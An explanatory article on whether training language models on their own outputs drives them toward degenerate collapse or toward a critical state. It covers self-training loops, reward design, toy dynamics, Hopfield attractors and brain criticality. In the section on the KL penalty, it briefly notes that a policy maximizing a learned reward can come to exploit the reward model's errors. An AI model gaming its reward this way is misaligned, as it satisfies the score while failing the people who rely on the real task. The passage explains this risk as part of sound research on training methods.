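# Does training on a model's own outputs push it toward collapse or toward a critical state?

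## Training loops that feed a model its own output

Self-referential training means training a machine-learning model on output from that model or an earlier version of it. The output may serve as training data, as a target that later outputs must match, or as a reward that ranks those outputs. The practice is widespread. Developers fine-tune language models on the models' own answers, and reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque point out in *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) that even a model trained on ordinary web pages learns partly from machine-written text.

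A language model is a network that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by drawing a token from those probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating the process. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the text in the training set becomes more probable. If people wrote that text, the model's target stays fixed during training. In a self-referential loop, the training data depend on the current model, as *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so the target shifts whenever an update changes the model.

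Researchers have described two states in which such loops might end. One is a degenerate state, in which a model gives nearly the same output whatever the input or random draw. The other is a critical state, the balance point between dying and runaway activity that some neuroscientists ascribe to the brain. To decide between them, we first need to distinguish the several kinds of training that "loop" covers, and the different kinds of time in which a model can settle down or run away.

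### What the model supplies

In recursive training, each generation of a model trains wholly or partly on samples from the previous generation. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe each round's training set as a mixture, with a share s from the current model and 1 − s from human-made data. When s = 1, the loop is closed, and a rare fact lost in one round cannot return in the next. Training on synthetic data does not always create a loop. In Self-Instruct, for example, a fixed model writes a set of exercises once and is then trained on them once, so the updated model never generates its own training data.

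In other methods, the model supplies its own training target. A network may learn, for example, to use one part of a photograph to predict its own representation of another part. A representation is the list of numbers that the network's layers compute from an input. If it were the same for every input, the prediction would be perfect but useless. Language models have a related method, on-policy self-distillation, in which one model acts as both teacher and student. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which the two roles share parameters but only the teacher sees some extra information about the problem. This information keeps the loop from being closed. The student writes an answer and then learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities along it. In the version described in *VASPO* (2026), the update treats the teacher's probabilities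 as constants, so the gradient flows only through the student's probabilities.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own samples, but in the standard forms the scores for those samples come from outside the model. Researchers call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The policy produces several answers, a reward function scores each one, and the update makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. Two versions of reinforcement learning dominate the training of language models.

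*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a model on examples of questions with good answers. They then collect human preferences between pieces of text and use them to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers. Finally, they use those scores to train the policy, the model that produces the answers. The reward model usually starts from the same fine-tuned model as the policy, but human preferences also shape its scores.

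Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with a known solution or running a program's tests. Lambert dates the name to his group's work on Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe, in the autumn of 2024. Whether a reward model or an automatic check scores the answers, the model still has a good deal of influence over its own training, because only answers that it samples can be rewarded.

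In the last kind of loop, the model also judges its own output. In test-time reinforcement learning, the method of *TTRL* (2025), a model answers the same unlabelled question many times. The majority answer is treated as correct, and each sample earns a reward of 1 if it matches that answer and 0 if it doesn't. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, call such signals "self-referential rewards". *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the wider field, also places Self-Rewarding Language Models in this category. In that method, the model grades its own responses.

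*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the source of the reward has practical consequences. It contrasts intrinsic rewards, which come from the policy's own confidence or from agreement among its samples, with external rewards from sources such as compilers and proof checkers. A proof checker stays equally reliable throughout training, whereas a majority vote among the policy's samples rewards any mistake the policy makes consistently.

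### Entropy and the KL penalty

The usual measure of a policy's variety is its entropy, which is the sum of −p ln p over all the answers, where p is each answer's probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a question has four acceptable answers, a policy that gives each a probability of 0.25 has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. A policy that gives one answer a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each has an entropy of 0.17 nats. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of answers, which is 4 for the first policy and about 1.2 for the second. In a hundred draws from the second policy, each of the three less likely answers would appear about once.

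A benchmark that counts correct answers would show no loss here because all four answers are acceptable. Researchers mostly report a language model's policy entropy per token, averaged over the text, so a figure such as 0.3 nats describes the choice of the next word or word piece rather than the choice among whole answers.

Entropy describes one distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, compares two. For a policy π and a reference π_ref it is the sum of π ln(π/π_ref) over the answers, and it is zero only if the two agree. Going from the even policy above to the concentrated one amounts to a divergence of 1.22 nats. Developers use this quantity as a brake. In place of the expected reward alone, they maximize

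expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is often the model as it stood before reinforcement learning and β sets the strength of the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason: a policy that maximizes a learned reward and nothing else may come to exploit the errors of the reward model.

A KL penalty limits drift only while its reference model stays fixed. In the solution that He and colleagues use in their analysis, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the weight of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, and one earns a reward of 1 and the other 0. The rewarded answer ends at a probability of 0.73 with β = 1 and 0.993 with β = 0.2. More training with the same reward and reference does not raise it further.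 But if each round uses the latest optimal policy as its new reference, the factors multiply. Five rounds at β = 1 then also bring the probability to 0.993, and a sixth raises it further.

### Four clocks

A dynamical system is a state together with a rule that turns it into the next state. A language model fits that description in several ways at once. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, separates three "clocks", for layers, optimizer steps and generated tokens, and describes successive model versions as "a fourth and much slower clock". He also records, for each borrowed concept, whether anyone has proved it in a simplified model, measured it in trained networks or only conjectured it. The meaning of "critical" changes from clock to clock:

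| Clock | State | One tick | What "critical" refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | The network's activity for one input | The next layer transforms the activity | The border between fading and exploding differences as signals pass through the layers |
| Generated tokens | The text so far | The model appends a token | A sampling temperature between repetitive and incoherent text |
| Optimizer steps | The weights | One update of the weights | The largest step size before updates overshoot |
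| Model generations | The whole trained model | A successor trains on its output | Farid lists no meaning |

A claim about one clock does not by itself establish anything about another. In Farid's own experiments, Pythia models of several sizes continued 40 prompts by always choosing the most probable token. At every size, between 33 and 37 of the continuations ended in the same words repeated exactly. That is a degenerate state on the token clock, but the models' weights did not change. GPT-2, an older model, produced coherent text in 82 per cent of cases when sampled randomly at a temperature of 0.8. (A higher temperature flattens the next-token probabilities and a lower one sharpens them.) The repetition therefore did not show that the weights had lost variety, and a model can lose variety over generations of training without ever repeating a sentence.

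In self-training, the timescales of token generation, optimizer steps and model generations interact. The text a model generates becomes training data, and the resulting weights define the next generation of the model. But inferring a change on one timescale from a measurement on another also requires evidence for the link between them.

### One loop worked in full

A toy loop on the clock of model generations shows how little it takes to change the outcome. A question has two possible answers, with probabilities p and 1 − p. Each round raises both probabilities to a power k and rescales them to sum to one:

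p′ = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

For a single choice, this is the same as sampling at temperature 1/k. So k = 2 describes a model that samples at temperature 0.5 and a successor that copies the resulting frequencies exactly. Each round raises the odds, p/(1 − p), to the power k, which multiplies the log-odds by k. After m rounds, the log-odds are k^m times their original value.

An equilibrium is a value that the rule leaves unchanged. It is stable if nearby values move back toward it and unstable if they move away. With k = 2 there are three equilibria, at 0, one half and 1. If p starts at 0.6, it rises to 0.69, 0.84 and 0.96, then passes 0.99 in the fourth round. The equilibrium at one half is unstable because a small gap roughly doubles with each round, from 0.51 to 0.52 to 0.54. The equilibria at 0 and 1 are stable. A start at 0.4 falls to 0 as quickly as a start at 0.6 rises to 1, so whichever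 answer starts ahead wins, whether or not it is correct. *Co-RL* (2026) proves that one half is also an unstable equilibrium when a model learns from its own majority vote, and that training reinforces whichever side is ahead.

With k = 0.5, the stability reverses. The start at 0.6 goes to 0.55, 0.53 and 0.51 and settles at one half. The outputs stay varied, but if the answer that started at 0.6 was correct, the model loses that knowledge and ends up guessing.

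With k = 1 the rule leaves p unchanged, so every p is an equilibrium. Only sampling noise moves p, and nothing pulls it back. If each successor learns from 100 samples, a starting p of 0.6 shifts by about 0.05 in a typical round, and the next round starts from the new value. Eventually all 100 samples show the same answer. The other answer then has probability zero, and the process never leaves this state, which is called an absorbing state. Xie and Hu show more generally that in a fully synthetic loop the distribution ends on a single outcome, and the chance of ending on a given outcome equals its initial probability. Every run that starts at 0.6 therefore ends at 0 or 1, although the average of p over many runs stays at 0.6.

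Real training has no explicit parameter k, but Sumit and colleagues came close to measuring one. They first show that if a model trains on exact samples from its own distribution, the expected update is zero, because the pushes toward different answers cancel when each answer occurs as often as the model predicts. This is the case k = 1. They then had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, answer 3,000 trivia questions and train on its own answers, repeating the cycle for five rounds. Its entropy fell from 0.293 nats per token in round 0 to 0.117 in round 4.

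They trace the fall to two routine choices. The loop trained on every answer twice, and it sampled with top-p truncation at 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold 95 per cent of the probability. The standard loop retained 79.5 per cent of the entropy per round. Switching off truncation alone raised that to 85.6 per cent, and training on each answer once alone raised it to 94.4 per cent. With both changes the entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 nats in round 0 and 0.296 in round 4, although this was only one run. Accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test hardly changed in the standard loop (0.573 before, 0.567 after), so the usual scores would not have revealed the sharpening.

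The toy loop leaves out the fact that a language model chooses tokens, not whole answers. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that lowering the temperature of each token differs from raising the probabilities of complete answers to a power. For example, a first token A might have probability 0.4 and lead to one possible ending, while B has probability 0.6 and leads to six equally likely endings. Squaring the probabilities of the complete answers gives A 73 per cent of the total, but squaring the first-token probabilities gives it only 31 per cent, so the two procedures can sharpen toward different answers.

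### Two hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that self-referential loops drive models into degenerate states. In the toy loop, this hypothesis concerns p. It holds for k = 2, fails for k = 0.5, and holds for k = 1 only because of noise. The second hypothesis is that such loops drive models to critical states, where disturbances neither die out nor grow on average. Its closest equivalent in the toy loop concerns k. Each round multiplies a small departure of p from one half by k, so the balance point is k = 1.

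Evidence that the loop pushes a model toward collapse is not evidence that it pushes toward a critical state, because the loop changes p but not k. To reach the balance point, a loop would need feedback that lowers k when it is above 1 and raises it when it is below 1. A collapsed model also does not resemble a critical one, because disturbances near the collapsed state shrink very fast. With k = 2, for example, a policy at 0.99 moves to 0.9999 in one round.

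The feedback went the other way in the one real loop where something like k is visible. Sumit and colleagues report that top-p truncation left Qwen3-1.7B only one token to choose from at 73 per cent of positions at the start and 90 per cent after five rounds. As the model became sharper, it therefore also sampled its training data more narrowly.

*Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks* (Vock and Meisel, 2026) introduces a feedback rule that brings networks to the critical point from either side. Under this rule, weakly active neurons strengthen their incoming connections and strongly active ones weaken them. Without the rule, networks given plain gradient training on images of handwritten digits drifted away from the critical point, into the regime where disturbances grow, and classified the digits more accurately than networks with the rule. These experiments concern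 the layer clock and use human-labelled data, so they do not test training on a model's own outputs. They do show that these networks needed an added rule to reach criticality.

The most direct case for a connection comes from an earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (Vock and Meisel, 2025). They trained an image generator recursively and measured its Lyapunov exponent in each generation. The exponent is the rate at which small differences grow or shrink across the network's layers. It is positive for growth, negative for shrinkage and zero at the critical point. Over successive generations, it began slightly above zero, came close to zero around generations 15 to 25 and then dropped abruptly below it, just as the variation among the generated images vanished. In this experiment, the loop brought the network to the critical value but did not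 keep it there.

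## Attractors and what it means for them to collapse

An attractor is a state or set of states to which a system returns from all nearby starting points, and its basin is the set of starting points that lead to it. The generator in Vock and Meisel's recursive loop had reached a degenerate state when its images stopped varying. That state is an attractor only if the generator would return to it after a small disturbance. A system with several attractors is multistable. The toy loop with k = 2, for example, has attractors at 0 and 1, whose basins meet at the unstable equilibrium at one half.

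### What an attractor is not

A random process never leaves an absorbing state once it enters, but that state need not be an attractor. In the toy loop with k = 0.5, an answer whose probability is exactly 0 stays at 0, just as a category that drops out of recursively generated data never returns. But if the answer's probability starts at 0.01, it rises to 0.09 and then to 0.24, moving away from the absorbing state at 0. An attractor also need not be absorbing, because noise can carry a system out of it.

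A stationary distribution is a set of probabilities for the states of a random process that stays the same from one step to the next. For example, a ball might sit in one of two identical valleys, with random kicks that carry it across the ridge about once in a thousand steps. Over the long run the ball spends half its time in each valley, so the process has one stationary distribution, although the system without kicks has two attractors, one at each valley floor. An observer who watched for a hundred steps would usually see the ball in only one valley.

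Whether a point is an optimum depends on a score, while whether it is an attractor depends on the update rule. Farid gives the textbook example of gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss. Each update multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ here is the curvature of the bowl. With ηλ = 0.5, the distance halves at every step. With ηλ = 2.1, the updates overshoot and the distance grows by a tenth each time. The bottom is the optimum in both cases but an attractor only in the first. The toy loop with k = 2 has attractors at 0 and 1, even though its rule contains no score.

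### A memory built from attractors

The physicist John Hopfield described the standard example of a multistable network in 1982. It has N units, each in state +1 or −1, and a connection between every pair. A Hebbian learning rule stores patterns by strengthening the connection between two units for each pattern in which they agree and weakening it for each pattern in which they differ:

w_ij = (1/N) Σ ξ_i ξ_j.

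Here ξ_i is the value of unit i in a pattern, and the sum runs over the stored patterns. No unit connects to itself.

Recall works with fixed weights. The network starts in some state s, perhaps a damaged copy of a stored pattern. One unit at a time adds up its input from the others, h_i = Σ w_ij s_j, and takes the sign of that sum. This continues until no unit changes. The process must stop, because every change lowers an energy,

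E = −½ Σ w_ij s_i s_j,

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of units. A unit flips only if its state disagrees with the sign of its input, and the flip lowers E by 2|h_i|. Since the number of states is finite, the energy cannot fall for ever.

A network of four units that stores the single pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1) can recover it from the starting state (+1, +1, −1, +1). The first three units already match the sign of their inputs. The fourth receives an input of −0.75 and flips to −1, which completes the pattern and lowers the energy from 0 to −1.5.

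The inverse pattern, (−1, −1, +1, +1), has the same energy, so it is also an attractor. Researchers call it spurious because it was not one of the stored patterns. Other spurious attractors blend several stored patterns. If the network stores three unrelated patterns, the state that takes the majority value at each unit is also stable, because the input to each unit in that state is proportional to the sum of the three stored values, which has the same sign as the majority value.

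Stored patterns also disturb one another. When the network sits in one of P random patterns, that pattern contributes about 1 toward holding each unit in place, while the others add random interference with standard deviation about √(P/N). A unit flips if the interference exceeds 1 in the wrong direction. At P/N = 0.138 this happens to about 0.4 per cent of units, but each flipped unit adds interference for the rest. A large network still settles with fewer than 2 per cent of its units wrong up to that ratio, but above it the errors spread until the memory is lost.

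In *Catastrophic Forgetting and the Pseudorehearsal Solution in Hopfield Networks*, McCallum (2007) measured basins of attraction by starting a 100-unit network from 2,000 random states and recording where each start ended. With three stored patterns, 17 per cent of the starts ended in spurious attractors. The share rose to 64 per cent with ten patterns and 100 per cent with 22. At some loads in between, a stored pattern was still stable even though none of the starts reached it.

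### Merging, takeover and disappearance

"Attractor collapse" can refer to three different changes in such a landscape, and each needs its own test.

Basins merge when starting points that used to lead to different attractors come to share one. For example, a Hopfield network might store three similar patterns, any two of which agree at 80 per cent of the units and differ at 20 per cent, an overlap of 0.6. When the network is in one of these patterns, a unit where the other two disagree with it receives an input of 1 in favour of its current value and 0.6 from each of the other two against it, so it flips. The network then settles into the majority pattern of the three, and it does the same from each of the other patterns. If any two patterns agreed at only 70 per cent of the units, the opposing input would be 0.8, which is less than 1, and all three patterns would remain stable. An experimenter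 can detect a merger by starting the network near each old attractor and checking whether the runs end in the same state.

In a takeover, one attractor gains starting points from others that remain stable, so a list of the attractors would not change. To detect a takeover, the experimenter has to start from many random states and count how many end at each attractor, as McCallum did.

An attractor has disappeared if a run that starts exactly where it was moves away. This happens to the patterns stored in a Hopfield network when there are more than 0.138 of them per unit. An attractor can disappear through a fold, in which it meets an unstable equilibrium at the edge of its basin and both vanish. Some models of self-rewarded training contain a fold.

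Falling into an attractor is different from any of these changes. The toy loop with k = 2 ends at 0 or 1, but its attractors do not move. When a language model trains on its own output, both can happen at once. The weights may approach an attractor of the training process, and each update also changes the rule by which the model generates text. That rule may have its own attractors.

### Networks that rehearse their own memories

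Neuroscience modelling has a close precedent for training on a model's own outputs, in which networks retrain on patterns they recall. This was meant to counter catastrophic forgetting, the sudden loss of old memories when a network learns new ones. McCallum trained a 100-unit network until 90 patterns were stable, using the delta rule, which changes the weights in proportion to the remaining error. After it trained on ten more patterns, only about five remained stable.

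Pseudorehearsal, which Anthony Robins proposed in 1995, counters this forgetting without storing the old data. The network starts from random states, settles into attractors, and then trains on those settled states together with the new pattern. The settled states include both real memories and spurious patterns. When McCallum removed the spurious ones, using perfect knowledge of what the network had learned, it held about 30 patterns, roughly double the number under ordinary pseudorehearsal. A filter based only on the network's own energies did almost as well under some conditions. It used the fact that energy is spread more evenly over the units in a learned pattern than in a spurious one. In these experiments, training on self-generated patterns preserved memories, and it preserved more of them when the spurious patterns were filtered out.

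The outcome can be very different under the Hebbian rule, which keeps strengthening a pattern however strong it already is. A network with two unrelated patterns of strengths a and b shows why. From a random start, a large network settles into whichever pattern has the larger product of strength and chance resemblance to the start. (Recalling a pattern's inverse counts as recalling the pattern, since both strengthen the same connections.) It recalls the first pattern with probability (2/π) arctan(a/b). If a is 1.5 times b, the first pattern has 60 per cent of the total strength but receives 63 per cent of the recalls. If a is three times b, the figures are 75 and 80 per cent. Each round of rehearsal therefore tends to widen the gap.

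The weaker pattern remains an attractor until interference from the stronger one overwhelms it. Two random patterns of 100 units typically overlap by about 0.1, so in a network of that size the weaker pattern stops being an attractor when it has roughly a tenth of the other's strength. As many as 94 per cent of random starts can therefore go to one memory before any attractor disappears.

Meeter (2003), in *Control of consolidation in neural networks*, analysed this process as "runaway consolidation", in which one or two patterns monopolize rehearsal and come to dominate the network. Of the three remedies Meeter compared, suppressing transmission through the connections undergoing consolidation worked best, presumably because newly strengthened connections then can't influence which pattern comes up next. Limiting the size of the weights and unlearning both helped less. McCallum, reviewing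 the same results, judged that all three remedies helped only marginally.

Unlearning is the Hebbian step in reverse. The network settles from a random start and then weakens the connections that support the state it has reached. Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison suggested in 1983 that dreaming clears away spurious memories in a similar way. In McCallum's simulation, unlearning after each new pattern cut the share of random starts that ended in spurious attractors from 64 to 21 per cent at ten patterns. But performance got worse when McCallum restricted unlearning to spurious states, so the explanation differs from the one Crick and Mitchison had in mind. Random starts mostly land in large basins, so unlearning shrinks large basins whatever they contain, and the improvement depends on weakening dominant memories as well as false ones.

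Too much shrinking makes learned patterns hard to reach. Another procedure, devised by Leo van Hemmen, overloads the network with a block of 40 patterns and then unlearns repeatedly. In McCallum's test, the latest block stayed stable, but only 132 of a million random starts reached a learned pattern, and recall required starting with nearly 90 per cent of the pattern intact.

Variety in rehearsal also depends on what moves the network from one memory to the next. Fiebig and Lansner (2014), in *Memory consolidation from seconds to weeks*, point out that activity in an attractor network stops changing once it has converged. Most models of consolidation therefore add repeated bursts of random noise. McCallum cites a 2004 model by Walker and Russo in which noise during Hebbian rehearsal let the network rehearse patterns other than the dominant one.

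More recent simulations with more realistic neurons have had mixed results. *Differences in the consolidation by spontaneous and evoked ripples* (2024) models the replay of a memory that consists of a sequence of activity passing from one group of cells to the next. When the cells' dendrites (their input branches) were highly excitable, replay without outside stimulation strengthened the connections that were already strongest and left a sparser memory. Outside stimulation strengthened weak connections too, but the sequence lost some of its timing. When the dendrites were weakly excitable, the memory decayed. In *Emergence and maintenance of modularity in neural networks* (2025), a network with two half-formed memories kept learning from its spontaneous activity after training ended, and recall reinforced both memories. So self-generated rehearsal does not always end in a takeover. The learning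 rule, the source of noise and any outside input all affect the result.

### Loops and cycles in generated text

Researchers have also measured attractors in language models that generate text with fixed weights. In this case, the state is the whole text so far, which grows with every token and so can never return to an earlier value. Farid therefore applies words such as "loop" and "attractor" only to the most recent tokens.

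His main case is the repetition loop. When the model always took the most probable token, most of his 40 prompts ended in one. The median loop was 23 tokens long in GPT-2 and 22 in Pythia-160M. He then calculated how likely the model would be to leave the loop if it sampled at random instead. A model gives each possible token a raw score, called a logit, and samples that token with a probability proportional to e^(logit/T), where T is the sampling temperature. If the logit of the loop's next token exceeds the next-highest logit by Δ, the chance of leaving at that step is close to e^(−Δ/T) when T is low.

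This has the form of the Arrhenius law in chemistry, in which the rate of a reaction falls exponentially with the ratio of an energy barrier to the temperature. Here the gap corresponds to the barrier. Farid plotted the logarithm of the escape probability against 1/T and read the barrier from the slope. The slopes matched the measured gaps with a correlation of 0.997 in both models, and the median difference was 6.9 per cent over 22 GPT-2 loops and 5.7 per cent over 21 Pythia loops. Farid also proves that the law follows from the sampling formula, which makes the agreement less surprising, but the test confirms that the approximation holds at usable temperatures.

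The formula does not determine the size of the barrier, which grew as the model repeated itself. In GPT-2 the median gap was 0.36 in the second cycle of a loop, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. At T = 0.5, with a single competitor, these gaps give escape chances of 33, 0.9 and 0.07 per cent at the weakest step of the cycle. Each repetition adds another copy of the phrase to the context, and the model assigns a higher probability to the phrase coming again.

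In most loops, a curve that levels off fitted the barrier best, with a median ceiling of 4.2 in GPT-2 and 3.6 in Pythia-160M. A barrier that grew without limit at a steady rate could trap the model permanently. With a finite barrier, the loop is not an absorbing state at any temperature above zero, because the model will eventually escape, though this may take far longer than the length of the text allows. A typical GPT-2 loop had even odds of surviving one cycle at a temperature of 0.67 and 1,024 cycles at 0.40. Larger Pythia models had higher barriers, with medians rising from 3.0 at 70 million parameters to 4.8 at one billion.

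Farid tried three controllers based on this analysis, all on GPT-2. The first raised the temperature whenever it detected a loop. At a base temperature of 0.3, it cut the share of looping texts from 68 to 6 per cent, but 94 per cent of the texts remained repetitive. The second deleted the text back to the start of the loop and sampled again. It removed every exact loop at a temperature of 0.5, yet 91 per cent of the texts were still repetitive. The third adjusted the temperature continuously and produced coherent text in 21 to 83 per cent of cases, no real gain over the 82 per cent from the best fixed temperature. Farid attributes the failures to the controllers changing only the noise, when the text already written was keeping the model stuck.

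Attractors can also span whole passages. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase a sentence and then repeatedly paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds in all. The English test used 1,000 sentences written by people. The wording tended to alternate between two similar versions, so that each paraphrase resembled the one two rounds earlier, rather than moving ever further from the original.

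They scored this tendency as 1 minus the average normalized edit distance between texts two rounds apart, so identical texts score 1. GPT-4o scored 0.81, Qwen2.5-7B 0.86 and Llama-3-70B 0.60. A direct paraphrase typically had an edit distance of 0.68 from its source, which would be a score of 0.32. The models' scores indicate that texts came back close to their form two rounds earlier but did not repeat it exactly, since an exact two-step cycle would score 1.

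The two-step cycles probably arise partly from the task itself. If one text is a good paraphrase of another, the reverse is also true, so the previous version is always an acceptable next output, and the models already assign it a high probability. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving the model both the current text and the previous version and requiring the new text to differ from both. The cycle lengthened to three steps. Repeated translation back and forth, which is also reversible, produced two-step cycles too.

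The pattern persisted when the researchers switched at random among four prompts and when four models took turns. It also persisted as they raised the temperature, until the output became nonsense. Replacing 5 per cent of the text with synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62. However, the procedure favoured repetition because it generated ten candidates in each round and kept the most probable. Choosing among the candidates at random weakened the cycle.

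None of this shows that training on a model's own output creates such attractors, because neither study trained a language model on text it had generated. In the repetition loops, the barrier deepened because copies of a phrase accumulated in the context, and a fresh prompt removes them. The paraphrase cycles depended on the task and the selection rule, and they persisted even when more than one model wrote the text. Training must have shaped the probabilities behind both effects. But to attribute an attractor to training on a model's own output, researchers would need to test the model on the same prompts, with the same sampling rule, before and after that training, and compare the change with that in a copy trained on human-written text.

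## Criticality and the evidence for it in the brain

A system is critical when it is at a continuous phase transition, balanced between a state in which disturbances fade and one in which they grow. Physicists developed the concept for magnets and fluids, and neuroscientists have argued since 2003 over whether it describes the brain. Much of that dispute is about what measurements would establish criticality, and the same question applies to claims that an artificial network is critical.

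### Cascades in a branching process

The simplest model of criticality is the branching process. One active unit activates a random number of others, each of those does the same, and the cascade ends when a step passes with no new activity. The branching parameter σ is the average number of units that each unit activates. A cascade that begins with one unit has on average σ active units at the next step and σ² at the one after, so for σ below 1 its expected total size is

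1 + σ + σ² + … = 1/(1 − σ).

This gives an expected size of 10 units at σ = 0.9 and 100 at σ = 0.99. Farther from the critical point, the same increase of 0.09, from σ = 0.5 to 0.59, raises the expected size only from 2 to 2.4.

At σ = 1 the sum grows without limit, yet every cascade eventually dies out. If the number of units that each active unit activates follows a Poisson distribution, about 2 per cent of cascades survive for 100 steps. Those cascades have about 50 active units each by then, which keeps the average over all cascades at one. In general, the chance of surviving T steps falls as 1/T, while the activity of the surviving cascades grows in proportion to T. A cascade that lasts T steps therefore contains on the order of T² activations, so the chance of exceeding a size S falls as 1/√S. The probability of any particular duration T then falls as T^(−2), and that of any particular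 size S as S^(−3/2).

These are power laws. Each tenfold increase in size makes a cascade about 32 times less probable, whether from 10 to 100 units or from 1,000 to 10,000, so large cascades have no typical size. In the Poisson version, about 2.5 per cent of critical cascades reach 1,000 units, compared with about one in 100,000 at σ = 0.9.

Above σ = 1, some cascades never end. Their share is about 2 per cent at σ = 1.01 and 18 per cent at σ = 1.1. The transition is continuous because this share rises smoothly from zero.

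The companion measure, the Lyapunov exponent λ, describes how quickly a small gap between two copies of a system grows or shrinks. Over t steps, the gap changes roughly as e^(λt). *Defining and measuring proximity to criticality based on univariate time series* (Sooter, Fontenele and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a signal that at each step equals 0.99 times its previous value plus fresh noise. If two copies receive the same noise, the gap between them shrinks by 1 per cent per step, so λ = ln 0.99, or about −0.01, and the gap halves in about 69 steps. If the factor is 1 instead, the signal is a random walk, λ is zero and the gap stays the same size.

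The average activity of a branching process grows at a rate of ln σ, so σ = 1 corresponds to λ = 0. In a more complex network, σ can equal 1 even when λ is not 0. For example, a network might keep 100 neurons active at every step, which gives σ = 1, but have a positive λ because a change to one neuron soon alters which 100 fire. Researchers have applied both measures to deep networks, where the same mismatch can occur.

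### What separates criticality from its neighbours

When iron warms toward its critical temperature, its magnetization falls smoothly to zero, and the distance over which atoms influence one another's alignment grows without limit. When water boils at ordinary pressure, by contrast, its density drops abruptly by a factor of more than a thousand, with no such growth in correlations beforehand. In the interview *Keith Hengen and Woodrow Shew explore criticality and cognition* (Middlebrooks, 2025), the neuroscientist Keith Hengen compares criticality to a pot of water turning to gas. The comparison conveys a sudden change, but boiling is a discontinuous transition. A fold bifurcation is also discontinuous, because the system jumps to a different state. A system that collapses suddenly therefore need not have passed through a critical state, even if its recovery from disturbances slowed beforehand.

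The "edge of chaos" is the boundary where λ crosses zero and nearby trajectories stop converging and begin to separate. A network can also be critical at other boundaries, such as the one between silence and sustained activity. Marginal stability is weaker than criticality because it requires only that a disturbance neither fade nor grow. For example, a ball on a flat table is marginally stable because it stays wherever someone pushes it, but this system has no phase transition.

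A power law is even weaker evidence. Beggs (2022), in *Addressing skepticism of the critical brain hypothesis*, notes that repeated fragmentation and random mixtures of exponential processes can also produce one. In the interview with Middlebrooks, the physicist Woodrow Shew therefore requires a critical system to have scale-invariant fluctuations, which look alike at short and long scales, and to sit at a boundary where changing some parameter abruptly alters its behaviour.

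### How a system could tune itself

Self-organized criticality brings a system to the critical point, σ = 1, without outside adjustment, so criticality can be more common than it would be by chance. In the standard example, the sandpile model, grains land one at a time, and any spot that becomes too steep topples onto its neighbours. Most grains stay where they fall while the pile is flat, which increases the slope, until the pile is steep enough for large avalanches to carry sand off the edge and reduce the slope.

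*A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* (Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra, 2026) points out that the process needs slow drive and fast relaxation. Grains must arrive so rarely that each avalanche ends before the next begins. The process also needs negative feedback from activity to coupling, so that a burst of activity makes the next one smaller.

To see how the feedback sets σ, suppose that σ rises by 0.001 during each rest between cascades and falls by 0.00001 with each activation. These changes balance when cascades average 100 activations, which happens at σ = 0.99. If σ rises above that value, cascades get larger and push it back down, and if it falls below, they get smaller and it recovers. The balance point reaches 1 only in the limit where the drop per activation is negligible compared with the rise per rest. *Theoretical foundations of studying criticality in the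 brain* (2023) lists self-organized quasi-criticality as a separate type, for systems that hover near the critical point.

If the signs are reversed, so that activity strengthens the connections and rest weakens them, the balance stays at 0.99 but becomes unstable. A network that starts at 0.98 weakens further with every cycle, while one that starts at 0.995 strengthens until it passes 1 and activity grows uncontrollably. Positive feedback alone therefore drives a system away from the critical point, whichever side it starts on. Hebbian rehearsal has this kind of feedback, so it tends toward runaway consolidation.

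Neurons also have negative feedback. After sustained firing they respond less readily, and their synapses run short of transmitter. Erdi and Ribeiro (2026), in *Exploring the role of criticality in neural systems*, describe simulations by Richner and colleagues in which such feedback could keep a network stable, but a fixed balance of excitation and inhibition could not. *Critical role for resource constraints in neural models* argues that the mechanisms proposed for keeping the brain critical all depend on activity modifying the network.

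### Avalanches and dynamic range

The critical brain hypothesis holds that the brain operates near a critical point and processes information better as a result. Experimental work on it began in 2003, when John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz recorded spontaneous activity in slices of rat cortex on grids of electrodes. They divided time into short bins and defined an avalanche as a run of bins with activity, with a silent bin at either end. According to *Subsampled Directed-Percolation Models Explain Scaling Relations Experimentally Observed in the Brain*, avalanche sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about 3/2, the durations suggested an exponent of 2, and σ was about 1. All three values match a critical branching process. With arrays of 15, 30 and 60 electrodes, the power law extended up to the size of the array.

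Control experiments suggest that these avalanches depend on communication between neurons. *Statistical Analyses Support Power Law Distributions Found in Neuronal Avalanches* reports that the power law disappears when drugs disrupt that communication or when researchers shuffle the recorded events in space and time. Beggs and Clay Haldeman found in 2005 that drugs that increased firing and drugs that decreased it shifted the size distributions away from a power law in opposite directions.

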